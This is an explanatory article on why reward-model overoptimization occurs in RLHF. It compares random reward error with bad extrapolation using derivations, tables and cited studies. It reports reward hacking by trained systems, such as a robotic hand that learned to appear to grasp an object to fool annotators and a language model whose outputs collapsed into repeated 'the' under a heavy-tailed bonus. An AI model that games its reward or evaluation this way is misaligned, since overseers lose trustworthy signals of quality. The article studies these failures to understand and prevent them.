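# Random error or bad extrapolation: what causes reward-model overoptimization

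## What overoptimization is and the two explanations of it

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score predicting how much people would prefer it. The outputs improve at first, but then their quality often stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model fits its own training examples too narrowly. Overoptimization comes from relying too heavily on an outside signal. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

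Researchers have two main explanations for overoptimization. The first is that the reward model makes random errors, so the highest-scoring of many outputs are partly those whose scores happen to be too high. The second is that optimization moves the language model toward outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are systematically wrong.

The cause of overoptimization affects what a developer should do about it. If random error is the only cause, the developer should still take the highest-scoring output but expect it to be less good than its score suggests. If the reward model extrapolates badly to unfamiliar outputs, the highest-scoring output may be a bad one, and the developer does better to stop optimizing earlier or collect new comparisons on the outputs that optimization reaches. According to Lambert, it is an open research question which kinds of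 error cause the failures.

### From comparisons to a score

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. Developers often repeat these steps with new outputs from the language model.

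The feedback usually consists of comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two outputs and marks the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistical treatment, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each output a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that people prefer output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

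$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-reward output has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

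The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Comparing the scores of two reward models therefore requires putting them on a common scale first. The formula also allows for inconsistent annotators, who pick the worse output 27% of the time when the score gap is 1. Even a dataset that fits the formula perfectly therefore contains plenty of label noise, meaning comparisons in which the worse output wins by chance.

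### Two ways to optimize, and a measure of distance

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes its weights in many small updates that make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Either way the distribution of outputs moves away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the KL divergence. For an optimized model $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$ it is

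$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw outputs from the optimized model, work out how many times likelier each one is now than it was before optimization, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n there is an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Rank every possible output by the fraction $u$ of the starting model's outputs that score below it, and suppose there are no ties. Keeping the best of $n$ draws multiplies the probability of an output at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, so that an output at the very top becomes $n$ times likelier. The average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the kept outputs is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the expectation works out to $-1/n$. Hence

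$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.19 nats for $n = 2$, 1.4 for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect reward model has the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000 with a useless one that gives every possible output its own fixed but meaningless score. The KL divergence measures how strongly the scores shifted the distribution of outputs, not whether the shift was an improvement. Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL is risky for a related reason. During reinforcement learning, a language model can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and this drift still counts toward the KL divergence.

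In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward they maximize. According to Liu and colleagues, this penalty is meant to keep the language model from moving far from its starting point and exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

### The pattern, and what "how much" means

Researchers at OpenAI saw the pattern with human judges in 2020. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries, and varied the KL penalty to change how strongly they optimized against the reward model. Mild optimization produced summaries that people preferred more often. Under stronger optimization, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell, until the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

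A detailed curve requires many human judgments, which are expensive. A cheaper method is to split a set of comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize against one, and track the score from the other. Lambert shows a case from 2022 in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. But because both halves come from the same source, this method doesn't reveal errors that the two reward models share.

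Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges altogether with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The score from one of these trained models is the proxy reward. They could measure the gold reward as often as they liked while optimizing the proxy reward, and they found that the gold reward rose and later fell. Most of the controlled evidence on the causes of overoptimization depends on this design or a variant of it. Its weakness is that both scores come from similar neural networks, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlation between reward models could keep the results from transferring to human judges.

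A curve of this kind shows both a shortfall, which is the gap between proxy and gold reward, and a downturn, which is an actual fall in gold reward. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose that both rewards average 0 before optimization. The selected outputs then average 1.0 on the proxy reward and 0.7 on the gold reward, later 2.0 and 1.1, and finally 3.0 and 0.8. The shortfall grows throughout, from 0.3 to 0.9 to 2.2, but the downturn happens only in the last stretch, when gold reward falls from 1.1 to 0.8.

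A cause could therefore account for most of the shortfall and none of the downturn, so "noise explains most of overoptimization" is ambiguous unless we know which of the two is meant. Someone who uses the proxy reward to predict quality cares about the shortfall, while someone deciding when to stop training needs to know where the downturn begins. The downturn is easier to measure because it is visible in the gold reward alone. The size of the shortfall depends on how the experimenter scales the two rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average to 0 for every reward model and then rescaled the proxies.

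### Where the error comes from

For any prompt and output, write

$$\text{proxy}(x,y) = \text{gold}(x,y) + \text{error}(x,y)$$

This is true by definition. The dispute is over how the error varies from one output to the next, which depends on where the error comes from. It has at least four sources.

Label noise is the most familiar source of error. Casper and colleagues mention annotators' limited time, attention and care as causes. Because the reward model is fitted to all the comparisons together, wrong labels cause a diffuse error across its scores rather than each making one output's score wrong. This error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided the labeling mistakes are independent.

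Finite data would cause error even if every label were right. Many functions agree with the same set of comparisons, and which one training finds depends on the comparisons sampled, the initial weights and the order of the examples. The model class can also cause error, because a small network may be unable to represent what people value no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

The last source is outputs outside the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit. Optimization eventually produces answers so long that more words no longer help.

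Lambert's similar list includes approximation error, which comes from the model class, and estimation error, which comes from overfitting when the reward model is trained. He adds optimization error, which arises in training the language model. The equation leaves this error out because it affects the search for high scores, not the scores themselves.

In the random-error explanation, overoptimization comes from label noise and the part of the finite-data error that varies randomly across outputs. This is called regressional error, and it behaves like noise independent of true quality. In the extrapolation explanation, overoptimization comes from extrapolation failure, a systematic error on outputs that are rare or absent in the training data. The model class can contribute to this failure, because a function too simple to match true quality everywhere can still fit well where the data are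 dense but go wrong outside that region.

Finite data can cause both random error and bad extrapolation. Among familiar outputs, a small sample produces scattered errors. Far from them, it barely constrains the scores, and label noise that averages out in the middle of the data can shift the scores a lot at the edges. Similarly, a line fitted to a few noisy points can be nearly right between them and badly off ten units further on. Once training ends, a reward model is a fixed function that returns the same score for the same output every time. Calling its error random can mean either of two different things: that the error looks unrelated to quality across outputs, or that a second reward model, trained on a fresh sample, would be wrong in different places.

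### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Researchers often describe the divide using terms from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper describes a goal $G$, a metric $M$, and a regulator who admits only states of the world in which $M$ reaches some threshold $c$.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. A state with a large $M$ probably has a large $G$, but it probably also has large positive noise, so $G is predictably lower than $M$. $G$ is still higher than it would have been without selection. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

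Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. It has two forms. Under model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that is roughly accurate in the range people observed when they built it, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are negligible in that range but large outside it. Under a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, a problem that even careful calibration in light winds would not reveal.

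*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, illustrates regressional Goodhart with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but it is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, illustrates extremal Goodhart. He stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk, and at that extreme height is no longer a sign of athletic ability. *Embedded Agency* relates the distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change in behavior is sharp.

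The terms do not map perfectly onto the four sources of error. Manheim and Garrabrant count too few observations among the causes of model insufficiency, which places at least some finite-data error on the extremal side. An experiment in which more data reduces overoptimization is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. (Their taxonomy has two further categories, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expected the causal kind to look like the regressional kind in their experiments, and thought their models too weak for the adversarial kind.)

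An earlier version of regressional Goodhart appears in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest introduces a bias. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. They recommend using Bayesian methods to shrink the estimates before relying on them.

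The example shows only a shortfall. The decision maker overestimates the option it chooses by 0.85 but loses nothing by choosing it, since the alternatives were worth the same. People usually link random error with the shortfall and extrapolation failure with the downturn because, under normally distributed noise, a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward.

But the link depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and discrepancy, and finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normal. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, goal and metric become negatively correlated among the top values of the metric. To infer extrapolation failure from a downturn,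 one therefore also has to know something about the tails.

### Labels that are consistently wrong

Both explanations concern how the reward model differs from the labels people would give. They don't cover cases where those labels differ from what people want. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object. The annotators saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between them and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. They also cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

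Such mistakes all point the same way, so they are not label noise, and more comparisons will not average them out. Better coverage of unusual outputs does not help either if annotators would misjudge those outputs too. A reward model that reproduced the labels perfectly would have zero error in the equation above and would still reward the appearance of a grasp. Gold-reward experiments cannot capture these mistakes, because the model that supplies the labels is also the standard of truth, so the labels cannot be consistently wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their setting.

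## How selecting on random reward error produces a shortfall

In Smith and Winkler's example, every option is worth the same, so error alone determines which one looks best. A language model's outputs differ in quality. The share of a high proxy reward that is due to error therefore depends on how much gold reward and error each vary across outputs to the same prompt, and on how often very large errors occur.

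The standard calculation assumes that the error is independent of the gold reward, meaning that among the starting model's answers to one prompt, poor and excellent answers have the same distribution of errors.

### Normally distributed error

Write $g$ for an output's gold reward, $\varepsilon$ for the error and $p = g + \varepsilon$ for the proxy reward. Suppose that $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normal, each with mean 0. The share of the proxy reward's variance that comes from gold reward is

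$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

To find the average gold reward of outputs with a given proxy reward, consider the remainder $g - sp$. Its covariance with $p$ is $\mathrm{Var}(g) - s\,[\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)]$, which is zero. Because $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent normal variables, zero covariance between two sums of them implies independence. The remainder therefore averages 0 whatever the value of $p$, and

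$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid p] = s\,p$$

The number $s$ is called the shrinkage factor. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for distributions with any mean, and show that it holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range.

If gold reward and error both have variance 1, then $s = 0.5$, and on average half of any high proxy reward is error. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner of best-of-$n$ has an expected proxy reward of $\sqrt{2}$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Its expected gold reward is half that. The last column of the table shows the expected gold reward if the reward model had no error.

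| $n$ | Proxy reward of the winner | Gold reward of the winner | Shortfall | Gold reward with an error-free reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The shortfall grows with the number of draws, but gold reward never falls. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the proxy reward by about 1.0 and the gold reward by about 0.5.

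The shortfall is also larger than the loss in true reward caused by the error. At $n = 100$ the proxy reward is too high by 1.77, but selecting with an error-free reward model would have given an output only about 0.7 better. Best-of-100 with this noisy reward model does as well as best-of-16 with a perfect one. In general, the error multiplies the achievable gain by $\sqrt{s}$. A developer who knew $s$ could remove the average shortfall by multiplying every proxy reward by $s$, without changing which output is selected.

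With independent normal error, expected gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises, even if gold reward isn't normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the slope of expected gold reward against proxy reward is $\mathrm{Var}(g \mid p)/\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, which can't be negative because variances can't be. Gao and colleagues concluded from the same reasoning that the downturn in their experiments needed either a different error distribution or another cause, and they attributed most of it to extremal Goodhart.

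### Reading the shrinkage factor off pairwise accuracy

Developers rarely know the two variances. They usually measure pairwise accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the reward model scores the better output higher. Under the normal model, they can calculate the shrinkage factor from this accuracy, and vice versa.

For two random outputs to the same prompt, the difference in gold reward and the difference in proxy reward are both normal, with correlation $\sqrt{s}$. If $a$ is the standardized gold difference, the standardized proxy difference is $\sqrt{s}\,a + \sqrt{1-s}\,b$, where $b$ is a standard normal variable independent of $a$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign.

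Now plot $(a, b)$ as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. Both differences are positive when the point lies in a wedge with angle $\pi/2 + \arcsin\sqrt{s}$, and both are negative in the opposite wedge. Dividing the two angles by the full circle gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% means $\arcsin\sqrt{s} = \pi/4$, so $s = 0.5$, the case in the table. At lower accuracies $s$ drops quickly, to 0.35 at 70% and 0.21 at 65%. At higher accuracies it rises, to 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. With 65% accuracy, nearly four fifths of a high score is error, but selection still helps a good deal. Best-of-100 reaches a gold reward of 1.14, a little under half of what an error-free reward model would reach.

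The conversion requires accuracy measured against the gold reward, on pairs of typical outputs from the starting model. Annotators are inconsistent, so a reward model's agreement with them can differ from its accuracy. Suppose that the reward model picks the better output 75% of the time, annotators pick it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two then agree on only 65% of pairs, and a developer who took that agreement for accuracy would estimate $s$ at 0.21 instead of 0.5. If a benchmark pairs strong answers with obviously weak ones, ranking them is easier and the estimate of $s$ will be too high.

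### The same formula in self-improvement loops

The arithmetic applies whenever someone keeps the best-scoring of several candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses it for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The scoring error here comes from which questions happen to be in the set, so treating it as random is easier to defend than treating a reward model's error as random.

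All four rewrites are tested on the same questions and compared with the same current instruction, so their measured gains share part of their error. The shared error raises or lowers every gain by the same amount, so it can't affect which rewrite scores highest. The shrinkage factor for a rewrite's advantage over the others therefore includes only the error specific to each rewrite.

Hu and Tang checked the formula by scoring rewrites on 600 held-out questions. They chose a winner using some of the questions and measured it again on the rest. Across nine settings, the predicted ratio of true to measured advantage was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The formula assumes that the true effects of rewrites are normally distributed, and it predicted too high a ratio where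 they had heavy tails. Using their actual distribution reduced the average error to 0.034.

In a pre-registered follow-up, the final instruction's score on the selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Loops with large shortfalls could still improve held-out accuracy. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by about 14 points with 16 questions and 24 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the larger question set brought no clear benefit.

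GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, had similarly inflated validation scores. With 16 validation questions, its scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real improvement was 19.2. On Banking77, which asks a model to classify bank customers' requests, they rose by 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2.

The formula describes a single choice made on fresh questions, but these systems reuse one question set for many rounds. Hu and Tang therefore treat its predictions for later rounds only as a reference. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted.

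*SAGE* (2026), a prompt-optimization method, applies the same correction to its own results. The true effects of its candidate changes had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, and the average measurement error was 3.05 points. The shrinkage factor is therefore about 0.28, so a little over a quarter of a typical candidate's measured lead over the average candidate remains after the correction.

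### Heavy-tailed error

All of this can go wrong if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Student's t and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

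The tail of the error distribution matters because it affects how a very high proxy reward, the sum of gold reward and error, is most likely to arise. For a standard normal variable, values above 5 are less than 1% as common as values above 4. Extreme values are so rare that a very high sum most likely comes from gold reward and error both being fairly high. For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, values above 5 are 55% as common as values above 4. If the error follows this distribution, a very high sum most likely comes from a single enormous error, and the gold reward need not be high.

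A hypothetical reward model shows how rare, large random errors affect best-of-$n$. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the reward model's score equals it for 999 outputs in 1,000. The remaining output, chosen independently of quality, gets a random bonus of between a thousand and a million added to its score. Best-of-$n$ selects the draw with the highest gold reward unless some draws have the bonus, in which case one of them is selected and its expected gold reward is practically zero. The expected gold reward is therefore 1.52 for best-of-10, 2.27 for best-of-100, 1.19 for best-of-1,000 and practically zero for best-of-10,000.

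That is a true downturn, and the error is independent of quality. It's also invisible in pairwise accuracy, which for this reward model is 99.9%. Accuracy averages over ordinary pairs, while best-of-64 already takes nearly half its winners from the top 1% of scores. (The bonus in the example is bounded, so strictly speaking it has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same is true of any reward model with a limited input length, and they count a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well.)

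Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for optimization that accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed, and heavier-tailed than the gold reward by a sufficient margin, then average gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, a slightly misleading name because the outputs end up no worse on average than before optimization. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward instead grows without bound.

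They also simulated best-of-$n$ for $n$ up to 65,536. Gold reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, which for normal variables would mean a shrinkage factor of 0.8 and a pairwise accuracy of 85%. With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. They then paired each of three other error distributions (lognormal, and Student's t with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom) with two distributions of gold reward. In five of these six combinations, gold reward rose at first and began to fall at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked far later. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

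The Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, lies between the two regimes. Gui and colleagues prove that when gold reward is bounded and the error is independent, average gold reward levels off below its maximum with Laplace error, reaches its maximum with normal error, and returns to its starting value with heavy-tailed error. For comparison with the table, suppose gold reward is normal and both it and the Laplace error have variance 1. The shrinkage factor is again 0.5, but average gold reward cannot exceed 1.41. With normal error of the same variance, it reaches 1.77 by $n = 100$. Two reward models with equal error variances can therefore behave very differently under strong selection.

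When the error is heavy-tailed, the correlation between proxy and gold reward affects when gold reward turns down, but not whether it does. The downturn can come beyond the range an experiment tests. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with $n$ up to 512, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced downturns at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward was still rising at $n = 512$, although their theorem guarantees that it eventually falls back. A curve that only rises over the tested range is therefore weak evidence that the error has light tails.

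### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty need not keep a language model away from outputs with enormous errors. Their construction changes the starting model very slightly: it raises the total probability of outputs with a proxy reward above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, and leaves the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold alone. The boosted outputs each score more than $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

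$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{proxy} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the whole expression shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

Suppose the starting model's probability of exceeding a proxy reward of $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A modified model that exceeds 1,000 with 1% probability gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A model that exceeds 1,000,000 with 0.001% probability gains just as much, at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward were standard normal, exceeding 1,000 with 1% probability would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

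In the heavy-tailed case, the modified model behaves like the starting model almost all the time. So if gold reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes while the average proxy reward grows arbitrarily large. This part of the argument doesn't require error and gold reward to be independent.

The theorem shows that such models exist and score extremely well on the penalized objective, but not that training would find one. In the example, the starting model exceeds 1,000 once in a billion outputs, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that it samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would grow together during training, which leaves room for gold reward to improve.

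Kwa and colleagues produced the failure on purpose. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the outputs turned into long strings of "the". The experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail in practice when the reward has a heavy tail, though Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure. It is weaker evidence about random error, because a bonus for repeating one word is a systematic error that optimization can exploit step by step.

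*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which raises the probability ratios to a power before averaging and so penalizes large ratios much more. In the example above, the more extreme model now gets a larger penalty: the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the model that exceeds 1,000 and 18.4 nats for the one that exceeds a million. For a broad class of heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average proxy reward. They also prove that under best-of-$n$ the proxy reward can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$, so best-of-$n$ avoids the runaway scores that a KL penalty permits. Neither bound guarantees that gold reward improves.

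### The tails of real reward models

Whether any of this matters depends on the errors that real reward models make. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They looked at the distribution of the scores themselves, reasoning that if the sum of gold reward and error has a light tail, the error almost certainly does too. (Two heavy tails could cancel, but they consider this unlikely.)

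Starling's scores for 16,000 short outputs from the chat model Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed and showed no sign of a heavy tail. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

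Random sampling gives little information about outputs with a probability below about one over the sample size, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03, far less than the gain from ordinary selection at the same divergence.

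This is reasonable evidence against extreme random errors in the range that best-of-$n$ normally covers, but weak evidence beyond that range. The study covers two fairly small reward models, its search ran for 1,000 iterations over a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences, and reinforcement learning reaches outputs that neither sampling nor this search would find. Zhang and colleagues also observe that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to add heavy tails artificially for their experiments.

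The measurements don't explain the downturns that Gao and colleagues found, because light-tailed independent error should not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think error and gold reward are dependent, because strong optimization may activate features that raise the reward model's score and lower the gold reward. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones. Measuring tails on different reward models can't settle which explanation is right, but independent error has another signature that doesn't depend on the tail.

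### Why independent error cannot push quality below the starting level

In every example so far, average gold reward at worst returned to its starting value. More generally, if the error is independent of gold reward, best-of-$n$ gives an average gold reward at least as high as a single draw from the starting model, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

For a fixed prompt, let $w(g)$ be $n$ times the probability that a draw with gold reward $g$ wins. If the error is independent of gold reward, raising $g$ shifts the distribution of the draw's proxy reward up by the same amount. The draw is then at least as likely to win, so $w$ never falls as $g$ rises. Exactly one of the $n$ draws wins, so $w$ averages 1 over the starting model's outputs, and the winner's expected gold reward is $\mathbb{E}[g\,w(g)]$.

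Now take two independent outputs with gold rewards $g$ and $g'$. Since $w$ never decreases, $g - g'$ and $w(g) - w(g')$ can't have opposite signs, and therefore

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\big[(g - g')(w(g) - w(g'))\big] = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g\,w(g)] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w(g)]\big)$$

Because $\mathbb{E}[w(g)] = 1$, this gives $\mathbb{E}[g\,w(g)] \ge \mathbb{E}[g]$, which is the claim.

If best-of-$n$ gives a lower average gold reward than the starting model, by more than sampling error can explain, then the reward model's errors depend on the output's quality. A downturn that stays above the starting level doesn't show this, because it could also result from heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality.

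The proof requires only that an output's chance of winning doesn't fall as its proxy reward rises, so it also covers other ways of optimizing. The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where one exists, multiplies each output's probability by a factor that increases with its proxy reward, so the same argument applies. Real training runs only approximate that solution and can damage a language model in ways unrelated to the reward, so a fall below the starting level is less conclusive for reinforcement learning than for best-of-$n$.

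The starting level must also be the average of the outputs being selected from. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, the current instruction may be better than nearly all the proposed rewrites. They prove that if every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions, a loop that keeps any rewrite with a higher score will get steadily worse, even though each change appears to be a gain. Purely random error causes this decline relative to the current instruction, but the chosen rewrite is still no worse than the average rewrite. An early set of runs seemed to show such a loss on Banking77, but the loss was not statistically significant, and the pre-registered runs didn't reproduce it.

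If reward error depends on gold reward, selection can lower gold reward even when tails are light, though not under every kind of dependence. Gui and colleagues prove that in best-of-$n$, normal error can push gold reward below its starting level if the error is largest for bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a downturn from the same kind of imbalance between right and wrong answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the discrepancy are light-tailed, but given these results, that conclusion can't extend to best-of-$n$ in general.

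Some real reward models do fall below the starting level. Gui and colleagues took a public collection of outputs with known correctness, 32 per prompt from each of four language models, and applied 13 reward models to five kinds of task. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, choosing the best of 32 with Starling-7B gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The loss was 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. The top-scoring eighth of outputs was less accurate than the average output in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on MBPP+. Independent error, however heavy its tail, can't explain the three cases where selection did worse than chance.

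## How a reward model goes wrong on outputs unlike its training data

Even when its labels contain no noise, a reward model can select outputs worse than the starting model's average if its scores follow a pattern that holds among the training outputs but fails on outputs unlike them. Gao and colleagues suggested answer length as such a pattern, and a toy version of their example can be solved exactly.

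### A noiseless example

Let $L$ be the length of an answer, and suppose its true quality is $2L - L^2$. Quality peaks at $L = 1$, falls to 0 at $L = 2$, and is negative beyond that. The training data consist of answers with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, each labeled with its exact quality. The reward model is a straight line fitted to these data.

On the range from 0 to $a$, the straight line closest to $L^2$ in squared error is $aL - a^2/6$. The best line for $2L - L^2$ is therefore $(2-a)L + a^2/6$, which for $a = 0.8$ is

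$$\text{proxy}(L) = 1.2L + 0.107$$

Within the training range, this is an excellent reward model. It explains 97% of the variance in quality and is never off by more than 0.11. Quality and score both rise over the whole range, so the line ranks every pair correctly. At $L = 2$, however, it predicts 2.5 and the truth is 0. More labels between 0 and 0.8 change nothing, because the calculation already assumes unlimited exact labels. (Fitting the line to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula gives practically the same slope.)

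Now suppose the starting model's answer lengths are exponentially distributed with mean 0.3, so that 93% of its answers fall within the training range. The line slopes upward, so best-of-$n$ always returns the longest of the $n$ answers. Its expected length is $0.3\,(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)$.

| $n$ | Length of the winner | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
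| 100 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.80 | −0.70 |

Gold reward ends up far below its starting level of 0.42, which independent error could not cause. Shrinking the scores toward their average doesn't help, because the ranking is wrong beyond $L = 1$, where longer answers are worse.

Labeling longer answers helps only partly. If the training lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the best-fitting line is flat at 0.67. It no longer scores overlong answers higher, but it gives every answer the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. A parabola would recover the true curve exactly from the original short answers. The failure in the table occurs only when the model is too simple and is applied to lengths it was not fitted to.

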